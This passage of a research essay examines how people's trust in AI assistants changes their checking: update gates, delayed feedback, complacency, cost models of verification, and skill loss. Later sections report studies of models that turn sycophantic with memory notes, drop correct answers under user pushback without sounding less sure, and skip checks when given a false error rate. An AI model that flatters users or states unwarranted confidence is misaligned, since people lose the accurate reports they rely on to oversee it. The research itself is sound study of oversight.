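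That average combines two very different kinds of response. In 67.3% of rounds, the report didn't change. When it did change, the slope was 0.949, close to the ideal. The researchers call this pattern a belief update gate, because the first question is whether a report changes, and only then by how much. The 0.949 slope overstates how well people update, since it excludes every round in which their report didn't change.

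Some reports may have stayed the same because of rounding. Someone at 90% should move by only one point after a success, and may not bother to adjust a slider for that. But rounding doesn't explain why inaccurate reports stayed the same. People whose reports never moved in 30 rounds started about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else, roughly 30 points. They ended 29.5 points away, compared with 21.1 for people who changed their reports at least once.

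People were more likely to change their reports when the outcome was further from what they expected. They were also slightly more likely to do so after a failure than after an equally surprising success. If beliefs change the way reports do, a run of correct figures may raise the analyst's trust more slowly than the ideal learner's, because no single correct figure is surprising enough to change her belief. A wrong figure that she finds would be surprising enough to lower her trust.

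### How long the damage lasts

Trust can take a long time to recover after a run of errors. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). People saw 60 invented trivia questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the truth. For one group, the AI's confidence was a useful guide throughout. For another, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in a row after the tenth question and then went back to normal.

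Bets averaged about 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the group that saw the confident errors, whose bets had barely recovered by the end. Five correct answers given with low confidence did less damage. When the researchers varied the number of confident errors, one error had no clear effect, three lowered bets by 0.8 cents, and five by 1.4 cents. Seven or nine errors didn't lower bets any further, although people's total winnings kept falling.

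When the confident errors were all in mathematics questions or all in trivia questions, people also bet less on the other kind, though that drop was a little over half as large. This is the opposite of the specific trust that Lee and See recommended. An analyst who reacts this way to a wrong operating income figure might start rechecking total revenue, which the assistant rarely gets wrong.

People were betting on their own judgment and could bet that the AI was wrong, so a low bet doesn't simply mean that they distrusted it. They may just have become less sure how to read its confidence. In the group that saw five errors, accuracy recovered to 90% over the last twenty questions, compared with 92% among people who had seen no errors, but the group kept betting less. That caution is hard to call unreasonable, since they had seen the AI fail badly on a third of the first fifteen questions and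 nobody had told them that the errors were over.

### Whether this asymmetry can stop the loop

If errors hit trust so hard, a few of them might be enough to keep people careful. Li and Steyvers' model gives a way to check. For someone whose assistant states no confidence, only baseline trust changes. Let a be the apparent error rate, and let r be the learning rate after errors divided by the learning rate after successes. Trust stops moving, on average, when the upward and downward adjustments balance:

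$$(1-a)(1-v) = r\,a\,v.$$

Since the believed error rate e is 1 − v, this gives

$$e = \frac{ra}{1 - a + ra}.$$

In the overconfident group, r was 0.46/0.29, or about 1.6. An analyst who learned at those rates and found errors in 4% of figures would settle at a believed error rate of about 6%. That is a useful margin of caution. If she skimmed and found errors in only 1%, she would settle at about 1.6%, which is below her 2% threshold, and would see no reason to check more. To stay above the threshold, she would have to learn at least twice as fast from errors as from successes. And if she found no errors at all, her believed error rate would fall towards zero however strongly errors affected her. (The value of r comes from nine minutes of watching dots, so these figures are only an illustration.)

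*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its simulated people lost 1.5 times as much trust from a failure as they gained from a success. When the robot was 90% reliable, their total losses were only 13% of their total gains. Gains outweighed losses even at 30% reliability. Simply counting successes and failures, with each failure weighted by 1.5, would give the opposite result, so other assumptions in the simulation must also have favoured trust. The result at 90% is more believable because it is close to the 17% that this count gives (ten failures times 1.5, divided by ninety successes).

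Trust can also recover for reasons unrelated to accuracy, though most of the evidence comes from studies of robots. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust fell sharply after the robot broke it, then recovered almost fully among people who got an explanation from the robot, but only partly among the others. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology with a sad face restored 44% of the trust lost in a delivery task and 38% in an information task. After as few as two errors, people became less willing to give the robot more work.

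*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites robot experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises stopped restoring trust as failures accumulated, and in which a broken promise did more damage than a simpler attempt at repair. This declining effect helps users, because a language model can apologise fluently for a wrong figure and explain how it happened without becoming any less likely to get the next one wrong. If the apology restores a user's trust, she loses the caution that the error had taught her. Nobody in these experiments worked with the same machine for weeks, so it is unknown how many apologies it takes before they stop restoring an office worker's trust.

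### When the truth comes late or never

In the dot game, people got feedback within seconds, on one answer at a time. The analyst got feedback in week seven, after about 700 figures. Delayed feedback is harder to learn from because people have to work out which decision it reflects on.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game. Once a minute, each player divided a few aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI recommending how many to use for attack and another how many for defence. The effects of each decision unfolded over later minutes, and players then saw a final score. They changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but the changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. Players often failed to identify the decisions that had led to the bad result,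 and tended to blame one of the two AIs.

The sample is small, and a time-pressured battle differs greatly from office work, but the problem is general. The analyst learns from the client's call that one operating income figure came from the wrong year's column. She might conclude that the assistant is bad at operating income. If it actually misreads columns whenever a filing lists the years in an unusual order, she will start checking the wrong figures.

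People may also blame a person for a mistake. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a course-planning exercise with 157 people in which a human adviser drew up a student's schedule, sometimes with an AI that caught the adviser's mistakes. Every student ended up with a valid schedule, but a mistake still lowered trust in the adviser, and people trusted the AI no more for catching it. The analyst's clients are in a similar position, since they deal with her and not with the assistant. If they spot a wrong figure, they may trust her less, and she will learn nothing about the assistant unless they complain.

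Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, note that physicians often don't learn how their diagnoses turned out, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see the results of an investment. In their study, participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's advice and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves expert accepted less of the advice as they went on, even though all of it was sound. The loop would instead lead us to expect trust to climb, because nothing happened to contradict it.

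Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the tiring effort, for people confident in their own judgment, of reconciling it with the AI's every time. The decline was smaller when the AI withheld its advice on randomly chosen decisions, which fits that explanation. The participants only rated themselves as experts, and accepting less advice isn't the same as believing that the AI is wrong more often. Still, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that people without feedback always come to rely on AI more.

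Taken with the flat results in Jones and colleagues' experiments, this suggests that without feedback, people keep roughly the trust they started with, and how much they rely on the system then depends on other things, such as effort or a deadline. For trust to climb, people probably have to treat the lack of complaints as evidence that the outputs were right. None of these experiments tested whether they do that over weeks of work. None compared different delays either, so it isn't known whether learning the truth after a day is nearly as good as learning it at once or little better than never learning it.

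Unlike the physician, the analyst can check the assistant's work without waiting for anyone. She can open a filing and find out within three minutes whether the assistant was right, so how closely her trust matches its accuracy depends on how many filings she still opens.

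## Why trust leads people to check less

An analyst who has come to trust her AI assistant opens fewer filings to check its work, and researchers explain this in two ways. One explanation is complacency. While nothing seems to go wrong, her attention drifts to other work without her ever deciding to stop checking. The other is economy of effort. A check takes minutes and is useful only when there is an error to find, so she checks less if she thinks errors are rare.

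If the analyst is checking less because she underestimates the error rate, showing her the true rate should make her open filings again. If her attention has drifted, she may accept that the rate is 4% and keep skimming.

### Complacency

Bainbridge warned in 1983 of what she called the ironies of automation, as Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recount in *Looks Fine to Me*. When a machine takes over the routine part of a job, the person supervises it and has to step in when it fails, but no longer gets the experience that would prepare them to do that.

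Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people did four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which people were supposed to notice. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

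After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey later reviewed studies of this kind in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

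In their model, if a person pays less attention and nothing bad happens, the experience makes them more careless, so they pay even less attention. This loop resembles the one between trust and checking, but it could run even if the person's belief about the error rate stayed the same. The analyst might still say that about 4% of figures are wrong, but have lost the habit of looking for them.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a simulation based on neural networks that reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effect of changing reliability, and the benefit of occasionally handing control back to the operator. So these effects don't require an operator who weighs the pros and cons of checking, though the simulation doesn't rule that out.

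The wish to save effort also explains much of the 1993 experiment. Watching for failures takes attention away from steering and managing fuel, but someone with no other tasks gives up nothing by watching. People also have more reason to keep watching a routine whose reliability keeps changing, because its performance over the last ten minutes is a poor guide to the next ten.

Lee and See acknowledged that someone who watches a machine only part of the time may be dividing their attention sensibly. We can't call that person complacent without knowing how much checking would have been worth the effort.

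### How much checking is worthwhile

The earlier example of the analyst assumed that opening a filing took 3 minutes and always exposed any error. Most checks are less certain, because people can read a draft for two minutes or twenty and still miss something. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how long to spend on a check like this.

Suppose each draft contains at most one serious error, and the analyst thinks the chance of one is e. If there is an error, the chance that she finds it within V minutes is

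$$s(V) = 1 - \exp(-V/\kappa),$$

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. This formula comes from naval search theory of the 1940s, and it describes someone who searches steadily without getting any better idea of where to look. The first minutes catch the most errors, because a later minute only helps if the earlier ones have failed.

An error she finds costs R minutes to repair. An error she misses costs c minutes later on, whoever has to deal with it. Her expected cost in minutes is therefore

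$$J(V) = V + e\,[\,s(V)R + (1 - s(V))\,c\,] = V + eR + e(c-R)\exp(-V/\kappa).$$

Each extra minute of checking adds one minute to the first term and reduces the last one, by less and less as she goes on. She should stop when the next minute of checking saves exactly one minute of expected cost:

$$\frac{e(c-R)}{\kappa}\exp(-V/\kappa) = 1.$$

Solving for V gives the best checking time,

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{e}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

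This q† is the checking threshold. If e is below it, even the first minute of checking isn't worth her time, so she shouldn't check at all. If e is above it, substituting V* into the search formula gives a catch rate of 1 − q†/e.

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, so a missed error wastes ten hours. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Believed chance of an error in a draft (e) | Best checking time | Share of errors caught |
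|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% |
| 4% | 7.8 minutes | 79% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% |
| 0.85% or less | none | none |

Trust could have a large effect on how much people check even if it barely changes which answers they accept. Jones and colleagues found little sign that a good record made people more willing to side with an advisor. But if someone's estimate of the error rate fell from 10% to 1%, the optimal time to spend checking would fall from 12 minutes to less than one.

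This is harmless if the belief is right. If an analyst knows the true error rate, q, the share of drafts in which she lets errors through is q × (q†/q) = q†, whatever q is. If the assistant improves, she works faster, but her finished work contains errors just as often until q falls below the threshold and she stops checking altogether.

A wrong belief is expensive. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and the analyst thinks it is 1%. She spends about 12 minutes less on each draft than she should, and errors escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Once the later costs come in, she has lost 33.5 minutes per draft. Lijo shows that someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still does some checking, loses

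$$\kappa\,(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

minutes per draft. The opposite mistake is cheaper. An analyst who thinks the error rate is ten times higher than it is wastes only about 7 minutes per draft, so it is safer to trust too little than too much. But the 12 minutes she saves by trusting too much are her own, and she gets them today. The later costs may fall on a client.

The exact numbers depend on the search formula and on the assumption of only one error per draft. But Lijo proves that, for any search curve, lowering the believed error rate never makes it worthwhile to check for longer. So an analyst who checks less as her trust grows may be behaving sensibly given what she believes, even if her belief is badly wrong.

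She would need a lot of evidence to justify stopping. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.85%, she would have to check about 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors.

Lijo tested the model only on another AI, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short company briefs containing nine figures, one of which might be wrong. Lijo told Claude that looking up a figure took 3 minutes and that a missed error would waste 10 hours, so checking all nine saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo also gave Claude the true error rate, it nearly always looked up either none of the figures or all nine, and it switched from none to all at roughly the 4.5% threshold.

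In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told Claude that the rate was 3%. Claude looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and missed a wrong figure in nine of the 40 briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only because it hadn't looked them up. When Lijo told Claude to treat the 3% as unverified, it called the rate unverified but still checked nothing in 26 of 40 reviews.

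This is a very clear example of checking less because of a false belief, but it isn't much evidence about people. Claude's instructions gave it the values of κ and c, and it mostly just did the calculation. An office worker rarely knows either value and may not think about them at all.

### From some checking to none

A small change in trust can also make someone suddenly stop checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and, if so, how hard to check the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The paper proves that the worker's best choice is always one of three: do the task by hand, hand it over and check it, or hand it over and check nothing. Doing some of the work by hand and handing over the rest is optimal only at exact ties, because the gain from handing over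 tasks changes linearly with the share handed over.

Suppose a worker is so bad at spotting errors that checking the AI's work isn't worth the effort. In one of the paper's examples, success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, and the worker gets 75% of tasks right while the AI gets 65%. Handing over a task then means an expected loss of 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units. If doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1 unit, the worker should keep doing it. But if the worker's estimate of the AI's accuracy rises by five points, to 70%, the expected loss falls to 0.7 units, less than the effort saved, and the worker should hand over every task and check none of them.

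In the model, a worker can check less than the employer would like even without bias or laziness, and even when the worker knows the AI's accuracy exactly, because the employer usually loses more from a mistake than the worker does. A better AI can even make the finished work worse, because people who are bad at checking may hand over tasks they used to do well themselves. Overestimating the AI makes this problem more common.

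Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from data, using a radiology dataset in which clinicians read chest X-rays with and without an AI. One clinician got 17 of 38 cases (44.7%) completely right alone and 15 (39.5%) with the AI, while spending about a third less time. The AI alone got 36.8%. By the model's estimate, the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. But the fall in accuracy is only two cases and could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

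The sharp switches also depend on the assumptions. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster the more a worker delegates, the worker may hand over only some tasks, and the change becomes gradual. Lijo's formula has no jump either, although checking time falls steeply just above the threshold. Real people are probably somewhere in between. For example, the analyst can vary how closely she reads a draft, but she either opens a filing or doesn't.

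### Trust as occasional checking

So far, we have treated each draft as a separate decision. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) asks when it makes sense to check a partner less over a long relationship. It uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each can gain in a single round by exploiting the other. Checking what the partner did in a round reduces a player's payoff.

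A player using the classic strategy of tit-for-tat checks the partner's last move every round and copies it, and each check lowers the player's payoff. Han and colleagues compare this with a trusting strategy that starts the same way but changes after three rounds of cooperation. From then on, the player cooperates and checks at random, in about one round in four. If a check shows that the partner has cheated, the player goes back to checking every round.

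With the paper's default values, each player earns 1 point a round when both cooperate, and each check deducts 0.25 points from the player who makes it. Two players who always check earn 0.75 points a round, while two trusting players average about 0.93 over 50 rounds. When Han and colleagues simulated a population in which players copied successful strategies, the trusting strategy was the most common as long as the deduction was fairly small. When it was more than about 0.3 points, players who always cheat took over.

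Checking too rarely was also a mistake, because the population included a strategy that cooperates until it has won the other player's trust and then cheats every time. Someone who checks one round in four loses an average of 4 rounds to this strategy before noticing, while someone who checks one round in fifty loses about 31 of the remaining 47.

The risk of exploitation applies only loosely here, because an AI assistant that copies a number from the wrong column isn't timing the error to when the analyst checks less. The useful part is the trusting player's strategy of making random checks at a fixed rate, however good the partner's record is. In the loop between human trust and AI confidence, a clean record leads to fewer checks.

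*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to other games and defines trust as reduced monitoring. This lets researchers measure trust from behaviour without knowing what an agent believes. The definition is useful for comparing people with machines but not for studying the loop, because it makes trust reduce checking by definition, so an experiment can no longer test whether a change in belief makes people check less.

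Perret and colleagues also find that checking less can help when players sometimes make honest mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players punish each other after a single slip, while a trusting player may miss it and keep cooperating. The analyst doesn't get this benefit, because a wrong figure is still wrong even if she doesn't notice it.

### Programmers who checked and still missed errors

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some described saving effort deliberately, while others described something more like complacency. One user recalled deciding that the system was doing a good job and that the work could safely be offloaded. Another always reviewed high-priority work before using it. But a third said that on busy days they might not notice they had stopped thinking, and a fourth realised they had stopped only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

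The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment about the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the check missed. The instructions warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

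People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one more check of their own, but many of these checks could never have found the defect. In 23 cases, they ran a generic check, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. In 40 cases, they tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of those the test exposed the defect. In five of those 35 cases, people misread the result, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

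In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should be zero. A test with a cancelled charge looks just as careful but would have passed.

These programmers often put their effort in the wrong place. Complacency and economy of effort don't explain this very well, because both are about how much effort people make. Spending longer on the wrong test doesn't help, so the smooth search curve in Lijo's model is too optimistic for tasks like this. People spent longer on the tasks in which they caught the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but part of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

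After three tasks, people saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they understood the results better, and their checks may also have been better targeted. The ground-truth feedback seems to have improved their checking, though practice probably helped too. Their confidence hardly changed, averaging 4.17 before and 4.09 after.

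Vigilance may also fade quickly. In the same study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One good result shouldn't change a sensible person's beliefs that much. For Biswas and colleagues' ideal learner, a single success raised trust from 90% to 91%, which would shorten the best checking time in Lijo's example by only about half a minute. If the drop is real, fading attention seems a much likelier explanation than a calculated decision to check less.

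The effect may well not be real, at least at that size. Only six people had a correct task in between. Their result was also about a quarter of the 39% that people managed when the silent defect came before the visible one. If vigilance had simply faded, their result should have returned to about that normal level.

I expect both explanations are partly right, but for different kinds of checking. Opening a filing is a separate step that takes time, so the analyst will probably notice she is doing it and ask whether it is worthwhile. Lijo cites a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes, and one of the programmers told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. But the analyst can stop reading a draft attentively without noticing, and still feel that she has read it. Her decision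 in week three to stop opening filings looks like a choice to save effort. By week five she was reading mainly for wording, and complacency explains that better.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Errors can also get past people who are trying just as hard as before. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions that come up when overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is safe. People answered alone, with help from Claude Sonnet, which offered up to three possible answers with reasons, or with help from Gemini, which split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

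When Sonnet was wrong, people answered correctly 36.7% of the time alone and 20.6% of the time with its suggestions. When Gemini was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% alone to 21.8% with its help. When the AI was right, people did better with help, by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, so their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% alone to 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that people were correcting far fewer of the AI's errors.

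Sonnet's suggestions appeared in random order, with no sign of which one it preferred or how confident it was. But when its preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions about deception and 16% of the time on a set about values, which is worse than picking at random. Sonnet may have given more persuasive reasons for the wrong answer, or these may have been questions on which people and AIs tend to make the same mistake.

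This is weaker evidence about trust than it first appears. People working alone never saw the AI's answer, so they weren't checking it. The study didn't track whether trust grew, and Shi and colleagues describe the results as observational comparisons, not as proof that the help caused the fall. Spending much longer on a question didn't reliably make people more accurate. The most likely explanation is that an AI's answer changes how people see the question, so they make the same mistakes it does. An analyst who reads the assistant's figure before she opens the filing could have the same problem, even if she trusts it very little.

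### Losing the skill to check

Over time, trust may also make people less able to catch errors. People who let an AI do the work get less practice at it and may become worse at judging whether it was done well, as Bainbridge feared.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested part of this idea in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, but only some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

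That comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak students with an AI could easily solve three. In the second experiment, they instead screened people with a short test beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the gap in problems skipped (10% against 7%) could have been chance. The third experiment found a similar pattern in reading comprehension.

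In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. People who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people without the AI. The groups had scored similarly on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task. Participants earned nothing extra for solving problems and faced no penalty for skipping them, so they had less reason to persist than an analyst whose name is on a brief.

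The AI users had probably missed some useful practice and become less willing to struggle, since 15 minutes is too short to forget how to handle fractions. Liu and colleagues measured how well people solved problems, not how well they checked someone else's solutions, so their study doesn't show whether months of AI use would make people worse at finding an AI's errors. Skill does seem to help with checking. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

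In Lijo's model, losing skill raises κ because errors take longer to find. Suppose the analyst correctly believes that 4% of drafts contain an error, and κ doubles from 5 minutes to 10. Her threshold rises from 0.85% to 1.7%. Her best checking time rises slightly, from 7.8 minutes to 8.6, but the share of errors she catches falls from 79% to 58%. Because she would be checking for longer and finding fewer errors, she could easily conclude, wrongly, that the assistant had improved.

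## Whether a user's trust makes the model more confident

The feedback loop between the analyst's trust and her checking can occur even if the assistant's tone never changes. But the loop would be stronger if her trust also made the assistant sound more confident, because people accept more of a system's claims when it sounds confident.

A user's trust could make the model more confident within a conversation, because the model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including everything she has accepted. The effect could carry over to later sessions if the assistant keeps notes about her. Over months, the approval of many users could also shape how developers train the next version.

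Most of the relevant experiments measure whether a model agrees with its user rather than how confident it is. Suppose the analyst writes that a company's margins rose last year, when they fell. An assistant that replies "they may well have" agrees without much confidence, while one that replies "no, they fell by two points" disagrees confidently. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy.

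### Within a conversation

By the end of a long session, the conversation might contain forty figures that the assistant stated without caveats and the analyst accepted. A language model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, so it might grow more and more confident.

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested a version of this idea and expected confidence to rise. Three models answered questions and received four neutral follow-ups per question, such as a request to elaborate or to explain the reasoning step by step. The table shows the change in stated confidence, in percentage points, from the first reply to the fifth.

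| Model | All questions | Factual | Technical | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

Only Claude's overall change was statistically significant, and its confidence fell rather than rising as predicted. Each model got only 15 questions, five of each type, so Claude's fall comes almost entirely from the five open-ended ones. On the factual and technical questions, the models started at about 98% to 100% confidence and had almost no room to rise. One follow-up also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which invites doubt.

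Harshavardhan also reports that GPT-5.2's calibration error rose from 0.36 to 0.63 over the five replies. This rise deserves little weight, because the error went down, up, down and up again, and the study marked answers as right or wrong on open-ended questions that had no single correct answer. In the control condition, Gemini got the same question in five separate conversations, and its error fell from 0.33 to less than 0.01 between the first and the second. Harshavardhan calls this natural improvement, but a model that starts afresh each time can't learn from its last attempt, so the scoring probably explains the drop.

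A model should become more confident during a conversation if it learns something useful, but not merely because the conversation has gone on longer. To separate these two causes, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, had four open models play guessing games where they named a city or an object from a growing list of clues. The researchers sometimes replaced a real clue with a placebo, which lengthened the conversation without adding information. For example, they asked whether the hint was valid and answered yes.

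Averaged over both games, all four models and two ways of asking, real clues raised the models' stated confidence by 3.5 points, while placebos lowered it by 0.7 points. Individual models' confidence changed erratically, and the models were badly overconfident throughout. In the city game, they guessed right less than a fifth of the time, and when the researchers simply asked for a confidence score, the score differed from their accuracy by 49 to 75 points.

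Another measure did rise with length in some cases. The researchers had each model label its own answer true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". In the city game, a placebo raised that probability from 52% to 67% in the larger Qwen model and from 74% to 85% in the smaller Llama model, though in the object game placebos lowered it in three of the four models. Asking whether the clues were enough to rule out every other answer worked better. In the city game, the probability the larger Llama model gave to the clues being enough fell from 14% to 3% after a placebo and rose to 28% after a real clue. Users don't normally see either number, so a rise in one can't affect their trust unless it also changes what the model writes.

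Like a placebo, the analyst's "fine, next company" gives the assistant no new evidence about its figures, so on these results it shouldn't make the assistant state more confidence. But "fine" is also mild approval, and forty approvals might raise its stated confidence even though one placebo doesn't. It would be easy to test this by asking a model the same question after forty acceptances and after forty neutral turns and comparing how sure it sounds, but neither of these studies did.

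### When the user pushes back

Disagreement has a clearer effect on calibration. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small open models trivia and science questions and then sent persuasive messages urging them to change their answers. They measured calibration separately at each turn T, by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

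$$\mathrm{ECE@}T = \sum_{k} \frac{|B_{Tk}|}{N_T}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_{Tk}) - \mathrm{conf}(B_{Tk})\bigr|.$$

Here B_Tk is the k-th bin at turn T, and N_T is the number of answers at that turn. For stated confidence, this error grew between the first and second turns in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, it rose from 22 to 42 points.

Some of that growth may come only from the model switching from right answers to wrong ones while sounding as sure as before. But confidence did sometimes rise. When the researchers measured Llama's confidence by the probability it gave to its own words, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose.

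The study isn't evidence that trust raises the model's confidence, because these users disagreed with the model and the loop concerns a user who accepts what it writes. It does show a risk for an analyst who has started to doubt her assistant. If she challenges a correct figure, the assistant may replace it with a wrong one and sound no less sure.

Zhang and colleagues offer two remedies. One, MTCal, is a small network that reads the model's internal state and estimates the chance that its current answer is right. The researchers trained it on the accuracy of groups of answers. For example, if 60% of second-turn answers with similar raw confidence were right, the target for each was 60%. With MTCal, the second-turn calibration error was below 10 points in all nine combinations.

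The other remedy, ConfChat, uses MTCal's estimate to choose what the model writes. For each candidate word y at turn t, it combines the model's own probability p with the estimated confidence c:

$$s_t(y) = \lambda\,p_t(y) + (1-\lambda)\,c_t(y).$$

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. From the second turn on, if a word was also a candidate in the first turn, its first-turn score is added to its current one. Suppose λ is 0.5, so that each score is the average of the model's probability and MTCal's estimated confidence. The model first answers "1912", with a probability of 0.6 and an estimated confidence of 0.8, for a score of 0.7. The user then insists on 1914. The model now gives "1914" a probability of 0.7, but MTCal estimates its confidence at only 0.3, so it scores 0.5. If "1912" now scores 0.4, its total is 1.1 and the model keeps its answer. With ConfChat, Llama's accuracy stayed fairly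 stable as the persuasion went on.

The analyst couldn't add either method to a commercial assistant because both need access to the model's internals. MTCal also produces only one estimate for a whole reply, so she couldn't use it to find which four of 100 figures are wrong.

### Across sessions

Many assistants now have a memory feature that extracts short notes from past conversations and shows them to the model in later ones. A user's beliefs can therefore influence replies weeks after she expressed them.

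For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong. GPT-4o scored the replies, agreeing with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

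With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic in 30% of replies and Claude Sonnet 4 in 36%. Adding a memory profile, which summarised what the student's conversations revealed about them, raised these rates by an estimated 45 and 33 percentage points respectively. GPT 4.1 Mini's rate rose by 16 points from an already high 73%. Providing the full conversations instead had much smaller effects on these three models, between 2 and 12 points. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25 points with the conversations but didn't change significantly with the profile. GPT 5.1's rate didn't change significantly with either.

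The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. Random conversations of the same length, written by other programs and unrelated to the students, also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. The study compared replies with and without two weeks of context, but didn't track whether agreement grew day by day as the students used the chatbot.

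Some of the rise with memory seems to come from what the notes leave out. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, and later asked models a question that the belief would lead them to answer wrongly. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 then gave the answer the user's mistake implied, counting only questions it had first answered correctly. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial memory systems.

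| What GPT-5.2 saw besides the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

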